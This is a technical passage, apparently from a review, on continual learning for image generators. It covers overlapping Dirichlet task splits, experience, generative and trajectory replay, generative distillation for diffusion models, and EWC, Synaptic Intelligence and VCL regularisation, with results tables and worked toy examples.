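In Dir(αp), α is the sum of the parameters of all the classes. Other researchers use α for the parameter of each class. *Benchmark Evaluation of Federated Learning on Multi-organ Images* (2026), for example, lists a separate α for every class and sets each to 0.5. With ten classes, 0.5 per class gives a total of 5 and about four effective classes per task, while a total of 0.5 would give about 1.4. Likewise, α = 1 per class corresponds to the α = 10 row in the table, which is a much more even split than the α =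 1 of Deja and colleagues.

The same benchmark describes a per-class value of 1 as uniform across all classes, which is easy to misread as giving each class an equal share of a task. At that value, every mixture of classes is equally likely, but a typical mixture is far from even. With ten classes, the largest class makes up 29% of a task on average and the smallest 1%.

### Dividing a finite dataset

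The formula assumes an unlimited supply of each class, but real datasets are finite. Suppose ten tasks of 6,000 images each draw their proportions independently at α = 1. Together they need 6,000 threes on average, which is about what MNIST contains, but the standard deviation is about 4,000, so some digits will run out while others are left over. Deja and colleagues give the formula but don't describe how they handled this, and federated learning software handles it in various ways.

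The Flower library's *InnerDirichletPartitioner* fixes the size of each portion in advance. It repeatedly picks a portion at random and draws a class according to that portion's class proportions. When a class runs out, the tool sets its probability to zero and rescales the others. The classes of the last images placed therefore depend on which classes remain as well as on q.

Another tool instead draws a separate Dirichlet list for each class, which sets the share of that class each portion receives. *Heterogeneity-Guided Client Sampling* (2023) gives the same procedure as a formula. Each image still goes to exactly one portion, but α here controls how evenly a class is spread over the portions, and the portions differ in size. In the example in Flower's *Source code for flwr_datasets.partitioner.dirichlet_partitioner* (2024), which divides MNIST into ten portions with α = 0.5, the smallest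 portion has 2,134 images and the largest 10,235. The example uses an option that stops adding images to portions of above-average size. According to a comment in the code, this option can make the division sparser than α suggests.

FLGo, a third implementation, uses Dir(αp) and lets the user set an allowed error, because an exact division may not exist for a given α and spread of sizes.

Using up the whole dataset also reduces the overlap. If ten tasks of equal size together use every image once, their proportions must average p, so a task with many threes leaves fewer for the rest. If s is the average chance of a match within a task, the average chance of a match between two different tasks is (1 − s)/9. If s stays at 0.55, this is 0.05, half the value for independent draws. At α = 100 it is 0.099, so the correction hardly matters. But two papers that both report "Dirichlet, α = 1" may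 have tested noticeably different amounts of overlap.

### What a recurring class demands

Deja and colleagues illustrate the problem with three small tasks made from MNIST. Task 1 contains images of the digit 1, task 2 contains images of 0, and task 3 contains images of 2 and some new images of 1. The model trains without class labels.

When task 3 begins, the model has to link some of the new images to those it was trained on in task 1. Nothing in the data marks which ones. They are different images from those in task 1, mixed with twos and labelled with a new task index.

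The model also has to represent old and new images of the digit 1 in the same place, which in a VAE means the same region of the latent space. If the 1s from task 3 get their own region, the model learns to draw 1s in two separate ways, each from only some of the examples.

If the model does combine them, its samples for task 1 should be better after task 3 than before, because it has trained on more images of the same classes. This is called backward transfer, and a model that freezes everything it learned from task 1 cannot achieve it. Deja and colleagues argue that the model should use the new real images to update what it has learned, rather than preserve its own distorted copies of the old ones.

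Task 3 contains no zeros, so its data doesn't help the model keep drawing them. The model has to change how it draws ones without getting worse at drawing zeros. Protecting all earlier knowledge equally would preserve its zeros, but also its poorer drawings of ones.

Recurrence also makes one thing easier, which the model of two clusters shows. Suppose that the second task contains 10% of the first cluster instead of none. The loss becomes

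−0.1 log w − 0.9 log(1 − w)

and is smallest at w = 0.1, so the mixing weight settles there instead of sinking to zero. The cluster survives, but with the share it has in the newest task rather than its share in all the data. On a Dirichlet split, plain sequential training pulls a generator towards the latest mixture in the same way.

### What remains of the task index

On a class-incremental split of MNIST into five tasks, the task index provides 2.3 of the 3.3 bits needed to identify a digit. On a Dirichlet split, the information it provides equals the entropy of the overall class mixture minus the average entropy of a task's mixture. For ten equally frequent classes, this is about 2.1 bits at α = 1, 0.5 bits at α = 10 and 0.06 bits at α = 100.

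At α = 100 the index is nearly useless for describing content. At α = 1 the index still narrows down the digit almost as well as before, but no longer identifies it. In the three-task example, an image from task 3 can be a one or a two, and a one can come from task 1 or task 3. A model that relies on the index to separate its knowledge will therefore separate images that belong together. Deja and colleagues found that most existing generators did worse on Dirichlet splits than on class-incremental ones, which they attribute to a lack of sharing between tasks.

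### Other overlapping designs

Dirichlet splits have no built-in order. Task 2 is no more likely to resemble task 3 than task 9, and the researcher cannot decide when a class first appears or how often it returns. Other designs, almost all from work on classifiers, control these things directly.

The simplest design blurs the boundaries of a class-incremental split. *Gradient based sample selection for online continual learning* (2019) tests this on CIFAR-10 with tasks that each keep 90% of their own data and take the other 10% from other tasks. If that 10% comes evenly from the other classes, the relative overlap is about 0.06, a third of the value at α = 1. The paper notes that forgetting is less severe than with fully separate tasks, but a classifier that stored 500 randomly chosen examples still ended with 0% accuracy on the first task and 79% on the last.

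The i-Blurry design, from *Online Continual Learning on Class Incremental Blurry Task Configuration with Anytime Inference* (2021), combines classes that recur across tasks with classes that appear in only one. *Online Continual Learning via Logit Adjusted Softmax* (2023) explains its two settings. The first is the percentage of classes that appear in only one task, for example 50%. The remaining classes are each common in different tasks, and the second setting determines how many of their images appear in the other tasks.

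In i-Blurry, the number of single-task classes and the number of classes shared across tasks are each the same in every task. Moon (2023), in *Online Class Incremental Learning on Stochastic Blurry Task Boundary*, lets these numbers vary at random, arguing that real data are unpredictable. In this version, called Si-Blurry, the researcher sets the share of single-task classes and the proportion of the shared classes' images to shuffle across tasks (*Is Prompt Selection Necessary for Task-Free Online Continual Learning?*, 2026). The model sees the data only once, whereas many other tests allow repeated passes over each task (*Advancing Prompt-Based Methods for Replay-Independent General Continual Learning*, 2025).

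Class-incremental learning with repetition gives more control over when classes return. Cossu and colleagues proposed a procedure in which the researcher lists the classes for each task and divides each class's images equally among the tasks that contain it. A class with 100 images that appears in four tasks contributes 25 to each. Cossu and colleagues argue that class-incremental splits exaggerate forgetting, because a system in settings such as robotics and driving encounters the same things repeatedly. The CERN detector data that Deja and colleagues used also partly overlap from task to task.

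*Class-Incremental Learning with Repetition* (Hemati, Cossu and colleagues, 2023) introduces two generators of such sequences. The first has one main setting, the number of classes per task. With five tasks on MNIST, two classes per task gives the usual class-incremental split, four puts each digit in two tasks on average, and ten puts every digit in every task. The second generator sets when each class is likely to appear for the first time and how likely it is to return in each later task. It can also repeat individual images, which makes arbitrarily long sequences possible.

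Using these sequences, Hemati and colleagues found that a classifier given only plain sequential training, which forgets completely on a class-incremental split, retained knowledge of classes that were missing from the current task. The advantage of replaying stored examples shrank as repetition increased, although other methods needed a great deal of repetition to catch up. A good score on an overlapping split can therefore come partly from repetition in the data, so measuring a method's contribution requires comparing it with plain sequential training on the same split. A replay method also controls which old examples return and usually includes all earlier tasks, whereas repetition in the data may bring back only a few classes.

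Task-free streams remove the boundaries between tasks. In Fuzzy-Split-MNIST, from *A Neural Dirichlet Process Mixture Model for Task-Free Continual Learning* (2020), the new task's share of the data rises linearly during a transition period as the old task's share falls. The "Dirichlet process" in the title refers to the model, not the split. The model has several experts, each with its own generator, and adds more without being told where tasks begin. To generate a sample, it picks an expert with probability proportional to the number of examples that expert has handled. The paper shows samples from all the tasks of ordinary split MNIST, but these do not show how well the model generates after gradual transitions.

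*Online Boundary-Free Continual Learning by Scheduled Data Prior* (Koh, 2023) uses streams in which the classes follow Gaussian curves over time, with a periodic version in which they return regularly. Such a stream has no moment at which a task ends, so the usual forgetting score has no starting point. Koh therefore proposes an information-theoretic measure that does not need task boundaries.

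## Replay of stored or generated examples

Replay restores the part of the loss that disappears when the old data are gone. In the two-cluster model, replaying points from the first cluster restores the log w term. The method is called experience replay when the replayed examples are real and generative replay when a frozen copy of the model produces them.

### Experience replay

Experience replay needs a store of old examples, known as a buffer. It works as follows:

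1. Train on the first task as usual and put some of its examples in the buffer.
2. On every step of a later task, draw one batch from the new data and another from the buffer.
3. Compute the ordinary training loss on both batches and minimise L_new + c · L_buffer, where c is the weight on replay.
4. At the end of the task, add some of its examples to the buffer, discarding others if the buffer is full.

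A replay buffer can hold a fixed number of examples per task, and so grow with the sequence, or a fixed number in total. *CLoG* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for image generators, fills a fixed-size buffer by reservoir sampling. Once a buffer of size B is full, the n-th example to arrive enters with probability B/n and replaces a stored one at random, so every example so far has the same chance of being in the buffer.

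Choosing the replayed examples more carefully seems to matter little on easy data. Yang, Feng and Chan (2022), in *A Benchmark and Empirical Analysis for Replay Strategies in Continual Learning*, compared eight selection rules for classifiers, including selection at random, by the classifier's confidence, and by how much a training step on the new data would raise the loss on each stored example. Almost all the rules did equally well on MNIST, while accuracy on CIFAR-10 ranged from 34% to 41%.

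### Generative replay

Generative replay needs no stored data. Shin, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Continual Learning with Deep Generative Replay*, introduced it in its modern form:

1. Train the generator on the first task as usual.
2. Before each later task, copy the generator and freeze the copy.
3. On every step, draw one batch from the new data and generate another with the frozen copy.
4. Minimise r · L_new + (1 − r) · L_replay, where r is the weight on the new task.
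5. At the end of the task, discard the frozen copy. The newly trained generator supplies the copy for the next task.

Shin and colleagues wanted to train a classifier, so they paired each generator with one. The previous classifier labelled the generated images, and the new classifier trained on these and the real images of the new task. On MNIST, split into five tasks of two digits each, the final generator produced all ten digits about equally often, and the classifier was almost as accurate as with replay of real old images.

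This procedure would be equivalent to joint training if the generator were perfect. Shin and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends heavily on the generator's quality, and they saw some loss of performance on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers that is harder to generate than MNIST.

### How much weight the new task gets

Shin and colleagues left r open, as a choice about how important the new task is. A common choice is r = 1/i for the i-th task, which Masip, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Learning of Diffusion Models with Generative Distillation*, took from earlier work by van de Ven and colleagues. Suppose the frozen copy reproduces the first i − 1 tasks perfectly and in equal shares. The new model then trains on the mixture

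(1/i) · p_i + (1 − 1/i) · (p₁ + … + p_{i−1}) / (i − 1) = (p₁ + … + p_i) / i

so every task again has an equal share. In the model of two clusters, r is ½ for the second task, which gives the same loss as joint training, so w stays at 0.5.

A constant r would gradually push out the old tasks. With r = ½ for a sequence of five tasks, the final shares from first to last are 1/16, 1/16, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2. In *Trajectory Replay*, Palma, Jones and colleagues (2026) derive the general rule that a task's share falls geometrically with the number of updates since the model learned it.

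The weight 1/i treats all tasks equally, which matches the full dataset only if the tasks are the same size. For uneven tasks, the weight would be the new task's share of all examples so far. The rule also assumes that replayed examples are as good as real data.

### Variants for GANs and VAEs

Wu, Herranz and colleagues (2018), in *Memory Replay GANs*, applied replay to GANs that receive a class label, with one class per task. The first of their two versions, joint retraining, mixes generated images of the old classes with real images of the new one, as above.

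The second, replay alignment, gives the same label and random code z to the new generator and the frozen one, and penalises the squared pixel-by-pixel difference between their images. This is possible because the new generator starts as a copy of the frozen one, so at first both turn the same code into the same image. The discriminator trains only on the new class.

Wu and colleagues scored the models by how often a classifier trained on real images recognised the requested digit. After ten MNIST tasks, both versions scored 97.0%, the same as joint training, while their implementation of Shin and colleagues' method scored 85.4%. That method used a generator without labels, so a classifier had to predict the digit in each replayed image.

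On SVHN, the two versions scored 81% and 76% after five digits, but only about 67% after ten. Joint training scored about 85% both times. The gap with joint training therefore grew as the sequence got longer, though the researchers' deliberate use of a small network may also have contributed. The score is also a poor measure of variety, because a generator that repeatedly drew the same perfect seven would still get full marks for sevens.

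*Learning latent representations across multiple data domains using Lifelong VAEGAN* (Ye and Bors, 2020) introduced Lifelong VAEGAN, which uses a GAN to generate the replayed images and adds encoders like those of a VAE. The encoders turn images into codes, which an ordinary GAN cannot do, so a user can also blend two images from different datasets by interpolating between their codes.

### How errors accumulate

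Under generative replay, the model trains on the real images of task 1 only during task 1. During task 2 it learns from copies of them, during task 3 from copies of those copies, and so on. The model has copied the task 1 images four times by the end of a five-task sequence and 19 times by the end of a 20-task one.

Suppose each copy loses 5% of the probability that the model gives to a mode, or kind of image. After four copies 0.95⁴, or 81%, would remain, and after 19 copies 38%. Later tasks go through fewer copies, so the average over all twenty tasks would be 64%. An average score can therefore look tolerable even when the model does poorly on the oldest task.

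Random errors build up more slowly. If the frozen copy draws 10,000 samples from the two clusters and the next model fits w to them exactly, chance alone changes w by about 0.005 per copy. These errors partly cancel, so after 19 copies w would typically be off by only about 0.02. Systematic errors, such as images that get a little smoother with each copy, do not cancel.

Shin and colleagues trained a generator and a classifier on all of MNIST, trained a second pair only on the output of the first, and continued up to a fifth pair. The classifiers' accuracy on real test images fell only from 98.8% to 98.6%. Four rounds of copying therefore did almost no harm to the information a classifier needs to recognise digits, but the generated images may still have lost variety, and the experiment didn't involve learning new tasks.

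Ye and Bors derived an upper bound on the accumulated error. For each task, the error on real data is at most the error on replayed data plus the Wasserstein distance between the two datasets, plus terms for sample size and for how well any single model could fit both. The Wasserstein distance is the average distance one would have to move the replayed samples to turn them into the real ones. The bound loosens as the replayed samples drift away from the real ones, but it doesn't predict how fast they drift.

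### What changes when a class recurs

In a class-incremental split, real examples of a class stop appearing once its task ends. After the task containing the digit three, for example, a slightly blurred generated three is the best example available.

When threes recur, the training data contain both fresh threes and degraded copies of old ones. A generator fits these data best by reproducing both in the same proportions. If every task has the same number of threes, then with a weight of 1/i, fresh images make up a fifth of the threes in task 5 and a twentieth in task 20. The weight on real images therefore falls as the copies have more time to degrade.

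The 5% illustration extends to this case if the 5% is now the share of good threes that turn bad with each copy. If threes appear only in task 1, 81% of the model's threes are still good after five tasks and 38% after twenty. If they appear in every task, the figures are 90% and 64%, because each task adds some good threes. But a model that ignored its own copies and learned threes only from the newest task would have no bad ones, as long as that task contained enough threes to learn from.

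Standard generative replay can't leave out the threes, because the frozen copy generates old classes regardless of what the new task contains. Doing so would require knowing which generated images belong to a class that has returned, and the new data may have no labels.

With a task index, the model can separate the replayed threes from the fresh ones. The two sets then no longer compete, but the fresh images also don't improve the threes the model generates for task 1.

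Experience replay avoids this particular problem because its stored threes are real. Its weakness is that there are few of them.

### Diffusion models on five tasks

Zając and colleagues compared both kinds of replay with fine-tuning on each task in sequence and with the L2 penalty on weight changes. Their diffusion model received the task index and trained for 20,000 gradient steps on each of the five tasks. The table shows averages over ten random seeds, and lower is better in every column.

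| Method | MNIST: final FID | MNIST: forgetting | Fashion-MNIST: final FID | Fashion-MNIST: forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 62.0 | 55.6 | 107.5 | 94.6 |
| L2 penalty | 46.0 | 13.1 | 95.5 | −1.8 |
| Generative replay, weight 1 | 10.4 | 5.4 | 31.6 | 19.6 |
| Experience replay, weight 1 | 15.6 | 10.6 | 31.3 | 19.3 |
| Experience replay, weight 0.01 | 6.4 | 1.0 | 18.3 | 5.4 |

Replay did far better than the L2 penalty. On MNIST, the average FID just after each task (final FID minus forgetting) was about 5 for all three replay runs, 6 for fine-tuning and 33 for the L2 penalty. Replay therefore preserved the old tasks without hindering learning on the new ones.

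Experience replay did much better with a weight of 0.01 than 1, because the higher weight led to overfitting. Each task had about 12,000 training images, but the buffer held only 200 of them. Even if every step replayed just one image from task 1, the model would see each of the 200 a hundred times during each later task. With a weight of 1, it started to memorise them. The lower weight largely prevented this.

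A weight of 0.01 would be far too low for a model without a task index. In the two-cluster model, the loss would be −0.01 log w − log(1 − w), which is smallest when w is about 0.01, so the first cluster would almost disappear. A model that takes the index as input doesn't have to divide probability between tasks, because the user decides how often to request each one. This is probably why such a small weight was enough.

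Zając and colleagues also tried several weights for generative replay, and a weight of 1 worked best. With both methods at that weight, generative replay beat experience replay on MNIST and tied with it on Fashion-MNIST. According to Masip and colleagues, sampling was slow, so this experiment had to use a fixed set of generated images instead of new ones at every step, which lost some of the variety that generative replay can offer.

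### Early and late timesteps

The overfitting affected only part of the diffusion process. The process has 1,000 timesteps. The early ones add a little noise to an almost clean image, and the late ones leave almost pure noise. Zając and colleagues measured the loss on task 1 at timesteps 50 and 700 while the model trained on the later tasks with experience replay at weight 1.

At timestep 50, the loss on the stored images dropped sharply after task 1 ended, while the loss on other images from the same task rose, which is the usual sign of overfitting. There was no such sign at timestep 700. Zając and colleagues suggest two reasons. Early timesteps contribute larger terms to the loss, so memorising the images reduces it more there. At late timesteps, the heavy noise makes the same stored image look different every time, so it is harder to memorise.

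Fine-tuning had nearly the opposite effect. The loss on task 1 hardly changed at timestep 50 but rose substantially at timestep 700. Removing a little noise from a shoe is much like removing it from a coat, so the model kept this ability when trained only on coats. It forgot how to turn pure noise into the outline of a shoe because that ability is specific to shoes.

### Why bits per dimension misses forgetting

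Bits per dimension, a common likelihood score for generative models, ranked fine-tuning above experience replay even though fine-tuning forgot more. The score is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the model gives to an image, divided by the number of pixel values, and lower is better. On MNIST, fine-tuning ended at 2.13, only 0.10 higher than just after each task, although it could no longer generate the earlier digits. Experience replay at weight 1 ended at 2.64, a rise of 0.72, but could still generate all of them. The score also ranked the two methods the wrong way round on Fashion-MNIST, with 3.62 for fine-tuning and 4.04 for experience replay.

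For a diffusion model, bits per dimension is a weighted sum of the losses at all timesteps, and the early timesteps dominate it. Fine-tuning barely affects the early losses but worsens the late ones, which contribute little to the sum. Experience replay at full weight overfits at the early timesteps.

The problem isn't limited to diffusion models. If a model's probability for a class falls from one half to one in a hundred, but it still describes the images of that class equally well, each such image takes log₂ 50, or 5.6, extra bits to encode. Spread over the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, that is 0.007 bits per dimension. Even if the probability fell to one in a million, the increase would be only 0.024 bits per dimension. Zając and colleagues therefore recommend reporting other measures such as FID.

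### How replay destroys fine detail

Masip and colleagues found that generative replay can also do worse than no replay at all. They divided Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 into five tasks of two classes and trained a diffusion model without a task index. To make generating fresh samples at every training step practical, they used DDIM, a sampler that completes the denoising process in a few large steps. They chose the smallest number of sampling steps that still gave recognisable objects, which was 2 on Fashion-MNIST and 10 on CIFAR-10.

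Images generated in only a few steps are too smooth. Trained on them, the new model learns to produce smooth images, and its own few-step samples are smoother still. After five tasks, the outline of a T-shirt from an early task was still visible, but the fine detail was gone. Replay with poor samples mainly damaged the early timesteps, where the model adds detail, whereas fine-tuning had damaged the late ones, where shapes form.

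The cause lies in what the replay loss treats as the right answer. Standard replay takes a generated image, adds noise ε to obtain a noisy version x_t, and trains the new model to predict that noise:

L_replay = ‖ε − ε_new(x_t, t)‖²

Removing exactly the noise that was added leads back to the generated image, including its blur. Masip and colleagues propose generative distillation, which uses the same noisy image but a different target:

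L_distil = ‖ε_old(x_t, t) − ε_new(x_t, t)‖²

The new model now learns to match the old model's noise prediction at x_t. Most of the blur comes from generating the image in too few steps rather than from the individual predictions, so matching the predictions passes on far less of it. This resembles the replay alignment of Wu and colleagues, which also trains the new generator to match the old one's output for the same input.

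The full loss is (1/i) · L_new + (1 − 1/i) · λ · L_distil, where λ balances the sizes of the two terms. The table shows the FID for all classes together at the end of the sequence, averaged over three seeds.

| Sampling steps for replay | Fashion-MNIST: replay | Fashion-MNIST: distillation | CIFAR-10: replay | CIFAR-10: distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 211.8 | 23.5 | 166.7 | 48.8 |
| 10 | 121.4 | 20.3 | 96.4 | 42.3 |
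| 100 | 57.5 | 23.7 | 66.5 | 30.5 |

Fine-tuning scored 68.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 55.8 on CIFAR-10, while joint training scored 15.5 and 31.9. Standard replay therefore needed 100 sampling steps to beat fine-tuning on Fashion-MNIST, and it didn't beat fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 even with 100 steps. Distillation beat fine-tuning every time, and it matched joint training on CIFAR-10 with 100 steps.

The target matters more than the quality of the replayed images. When Masip and colleagues replaced the generated images with pure noise but kept the old model's predictions as the target, the FID was 38.9 on Fashion-MNIST and 51.4 on CIFAR-10, much better than with standard replay. Using images from the current task instead gave FIDs of 65.0 and 62.1, respectively. Both substitutes produced too many images of the newest classes, so the generated images help preserve variety.

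Distillation adds only one pass through the old network per training step. Most of the time goes to generating the images. On CIFAR-10, a step took 383 milliseconds with fine-tuning, 1,882 with replay and 1,993 with distillation. Replay and distillation also keep two copies of the model in memory.

Experience replay with a modest buffer achieved results similar to those of distillation. It reached an FID of 21.6 on Fashion-MNIST with 1,000 stored images in total, and 42.3 on CIFAR-10 with 100 images. Distillation therefore makes most sense when keeping even a few real images is impossible. Its results may also be slightly overstated, because Masip and colleagues chose λ by running the whole Fashion-MNIST sequence several times and picking the best value, which a system learning from a real stream could not do. However, the same value worked on CIFAR-10 without further tuning.

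*Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) and *Trust Region Continual Learning as an Implicit Meta-Learner* (2026) combine replay in diffusion models with a penalty on changing important weights.

### Replay on more varied datasets

Zhang and colleagues tested replay on a wider range of class-incremental splits, using models that received the class label. The buffer held 200 images in total. The table gives a diffusion model's final FID, averaged over five class orders.

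| Dataset | Tasks | Fine-tuning | Experience replay | Generative replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5 | 115.5 | 28.6 | 90.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 5 | 139.8 | 52.5 | 35.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 115.6 | 132.1 | 73.2 |
| Flowers | 5 | 103.0 | 77.0 | 180.7 |
| Birds | 10 | 98.9 | 72.5 | 106.9 |
| Cars | 14 | 42.8 | 81.3 | 261.6 |

Neither kind of replay was reliably better than fine-tuning. On ImageNet-1k, with 20 tasks of 50 classes each and a buffer of 5,000 images, experience replay also scored slightly worse than fine-tuning (101.2 against 91.5, where lower is better).

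Different car models look much alike, so training on new ones causes little forgetting of the old ones, and fine-tuning came fairly close to joint training, which scored 28.0. Replay could therefore do little except add errors of its own. The car split also has only about 600 images per task, too few to train a good generator, and generative replay copied the first task 13 times.

With StyleGAN2, a GAN, both kinds of replay did worse than fine-tuning on all six datasets in the table. On CIFAR-10, experience replay scored 236.4 and fine-tuning scored 103.3. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to training repeatedly on the same few stored images, which made the model collapse onto a handful of outputs for the old classes and left it less able to learn the new ones. They mixed replayed and new images in the same batches, so these runs resemble the full-weight replay that overfitted for Zając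 and colleagues more than the version with a replay weight of 0.01.

### Trajectory replay

Palma and colleagues' trajectory replay, the most recent replay method for image generators, avoids generating finished images. It applies to flow matching, a relative of diffusion in which the network learns a velocity field. The field gives the direction and speed at which each point should move at every time t from 0 to 1, so that random noise at time 0 becomes data at time 1. The model generates an image by starting from noise and following the field in small steps.

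For each replayed example, trajectory replay picks a random time t, follows the old model's field from noise only as far as t, and stops. It then trains the new model to match the old model's velocity at that point. On the new data, it uses the ordinary flow-matching loss. If λ is the weight on the old tasks, the best possible field is

v = (λ p b + (1 − λ) p′ b′) / (λ p + (1 − λ) p′)

where b and b′ are the velocities for the old and new data, and p and p′ are the densities of points on the way to each. Where mostly old data pass through, v is close to the old velocity, and where mostly new data pass through, it is close to the new one. Palma and colleagues prove that following v produces exactly the mixture of old and new data with weights λ and 1 − λ.

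Because trajectory replay stops sampling early, it needs only 11.5 evaluations of the old network on average if a full image takes 20. Stopping early also makes sampling errors less harmful. In generative replay, an inaccurate sampler produces a flawed image that the new model then copies, whereas in trajectory replay it only leads to a slightly different point, where the old model's velocity is still a valid target.

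Palma and colleagues compared the methods on five-task splits of Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 and a three-task split of ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. "Equal" means every task has the same weight, as with r = 1/i. "Tuned" means they tried several weights at each task and kept the one with the best FID on validation images.

| Method | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
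| Joint training | 12.5 | 25.9 | 50.7 |
| Fine-tuning | 64.6 | 51.2 | 103.4 |
| Generative replay, equal | 63.9 | 92.4 | 91.3 |
| Generative replay, tuned | 35.0 | 43.3 | 88.4 |
| Generative distillation | 25.5 | 38.5 | 85.5 |
| Trajectory replay, equal | 22.1 | 38.6 | 70.4 |
| Trajectory replay, tuned | 21.1 | 31.4 | 70.0 |

In the two rows for generative replay, where the copies are imperfect, the equal task weights of the 1/i rule gave no real improvement over fine-tuning on Fashion-MNIST and did much worse on CIFAR-10. Tuning improved the FID considerably, but it lowered the weight on the replayed images below the equal-task value, so the old tasks got less than their share. For trajectory replay, the tuned weights stayed close to the equal ones.

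A further test supports the sampling-error explanation. Palma and colleagues replaced the small steps with a single jump, using a second network that predicts the average velocity over an interval. On ImageNet-100, generative replay with tuned weights worsened from 88.4 to 151.0, while trajectory replay stayed at about 70.

Another experiment used three tasks with recurring content. Each task was a set of microscope images of human cells in which the same 1,071 genes had been switched off one at a time. The sets were taken weeks apart and differed only in staining and imaging conditions. The model received both the gene and the task as inputs, so it could distinguish the conditions. After the third task, the FID over all three sets was 17.2 for trajectory replay with equal weights and 22.2 for generative replay. Most of the difference came from the oldest set, where the FID had risen to about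 71 for generative replay and was near 40 for trajectory replay. Generative distillation, which had done well on photographs, did worse here than fine-tuning.

Trajectory replay uses the old model's velocities as the target, so the new model still learns the old model's errors. Palma and colleagues expect these errors to build up over long task sequences, but none of their experiments had more than five tasks.

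## Regularisation of the weights

Regularisation penalises changes to the weights and needs no old examples, stored or generated. The L2 penalty applies equally to every weight, which mostly stopped Zając and colleagues' diffusion model from learning the later tasks. More selective methods have to estimate how much each weight matters.

### Elastic weight consolidation

The best-known selective penalty is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, derived from Bayes' rule. They treat the weights θ as unknown quantities about which the data provide evidence. After training on task A with data D_A, the posterior p(θ | D_A) gives the plausibility of every setting of the weights. When the data D_B of a second task arrive, Bayes' rule gives

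log p(θ | D_A, D_B) = log p(D_B | θ) + log p(θ | D_A) + constant

The first term on the right is the ordinary loss on the new task with its sign reversed. The second is the old posterior, which now serves as the prior. The old data appear only in this second term, so the posterior contains everything needed from task A.

If we could compute this posterior exactly, it would be the same as the posterior from all the data at once, whatever order the data came in. Overlap between tasks would not be a problem, because new threes in task B would add to the evidence from the threes in task A.

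For a real network the exact posterior is out of reach, so Kirkpatrick and colleagues use a Laplace approximation. It replaces the posterior with a Gaussian centred on θ_A, the weights at the end of task A. The slope of the loss is zero at a minimum, so the leading term is quadratic:

−log p(θ | D_A) ≈ ½ (θ − θ_A)ᵀ H (θ − θ_A) + constant

The matrix H holds the second derivatives of the old loss, which describe how sharply it curves in each direction. Computing it directly is expensive, and the Fisher information provides a substitute:

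F = E[g gᵀ]

where g is the gradient of log p(x | θ) for a single example x. Near a minimum F matches the curvature, and it requires only first derivatives, which training computes anyway. It also never gives a negative curvature, so the penalty cannot reward the model for moving away from θ_A.

For a million weights F would still have a trillion entries. EWC keeps only the diagonal ones, F_i, which leaves one number per weight:

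L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σ F_i (θ_i − θ_A,i)²

The penalty acts like a spring that pulls each weight back towards its old value, and F_i sets the spring's stiffness. The factor λ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues expected to find a good solution for task B close to θ_A because many settings of a large network's weights perform equally well. They tested this on classifiers, using MNIST digits whose pixels they shuffled in a different fixed order for each task. With plain training, the network forgot the first task, and an equal penalty on every weight kept it from learning the second properly. With EWC, it learned both. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated the result on shuffled and rotated digits, with slightly poorer learning of new tasks, in a paper with the same title as the original, *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural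 networks*.

Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2017) adapted EWC to VAEs in *Variational Continual Learning*. A VAE cannot compute log p(x | θ), so they used the lower bound from its training loss, both for the new task and for the gradients used to compute F. They also note that EWC adds a separate penalty for each earlier task, which requires storing the weights from the end of every task. Bayes' rule gives a single penalty, centred on the latest weights, with the curvatures summed.

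### What the curvature at one point misses

The Laplace approximation describes the old loss only near θ_A and can be badly wrong farther away, as the two-cluster model shows. Suppose that task 1 contains only the cluster at −5, and that training stops when the mixing weight w reaches 0.99 (a = 4.6). The loss on task 1, −log w, is almost flat there. Its second derivative with respect to a is w(1 − w), or about 0.01, so EWC penalises changes to a very weakly.

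Task 2 contains only the cluster at +5. With λ = 1, the model now minimises

−log(1 − w) + ½ · 0.0099 · (a − 4.6)²

and w settles at about 0.07, whereas joint training gives 0.5. The true loss on task 1 climbs steeply once w falls well below 1, but the curvature at 0.99 gives little hint of that.

A λ of about 11 would bring w to 0.5. If training on task 1 had continued until w = 0.999, λ would need to be about 72. The right λ therefore depends on how long the model trained on task 1, which is unrelated to how much that task matters.

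### Synaptic Intelligence

Synaptic Intelligence (SI), from Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017), in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, measures importance over the whole course of training instead of at the end. At each step, a weight's gradient times its change gives its contribution to the change in the loss. Adding these up over a task, with the sign reversed, gives ω_k, the part of the total fall in the loss that is due to weight k. If the weight moved a distance Δ_k in all, its importance is

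Ω_k = ω_k / (Δ_k² + ξ)

where ξ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The penalty is c Σ Ω_k (θ_k − θ_A,k)², with c as the overall strength. For one weight and a quadratic loss, this reproduces the old loss exactly when c = 1 and ξ = 0.

In the two-cluster model, the loss on task 1 falls by 0.683 as w rises from 0.5 to 0.99 and a moves by 4.6, so Ω is 0.683/4.6², or 0.032. With that penalty, w ends task 2 at about 0.34. This is much closer to 0.5 than EWC's 0.07, because the sum includes the steep part of the descent.

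The estimate is rougher with real networks. Gradients from small batches are noisy, which tends to make ω_k too large, so users usually have to set c below 1. Zenke and colleagues' derivation also covers only two tasks, so for longer sequences they add up the importances and rely on experiments to show that this works.

### Variational Continual Learning

Nguyen and colleagues' own method, Variational Continual Learning (VCL), keeps a distribution over the weights throughout training. Each weight has a mean μ and a variance σ², and the distribution after task t is q_t. For a VAE, training maximises

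E[lower bound on log p(new data | θ)] − KL(q_t ‖ q_{t−1})

with the average taken over weights drawn from q_t. For Gaussians, the divergence includes the term (μ_t − μ_{t−1})² / (2σ²_{t−1}) for each weight. This is again a spring, and it is stiff where the earlier data left little doubt about the weight's value. Nothing corresponds to λ, so there is no strength to tune.

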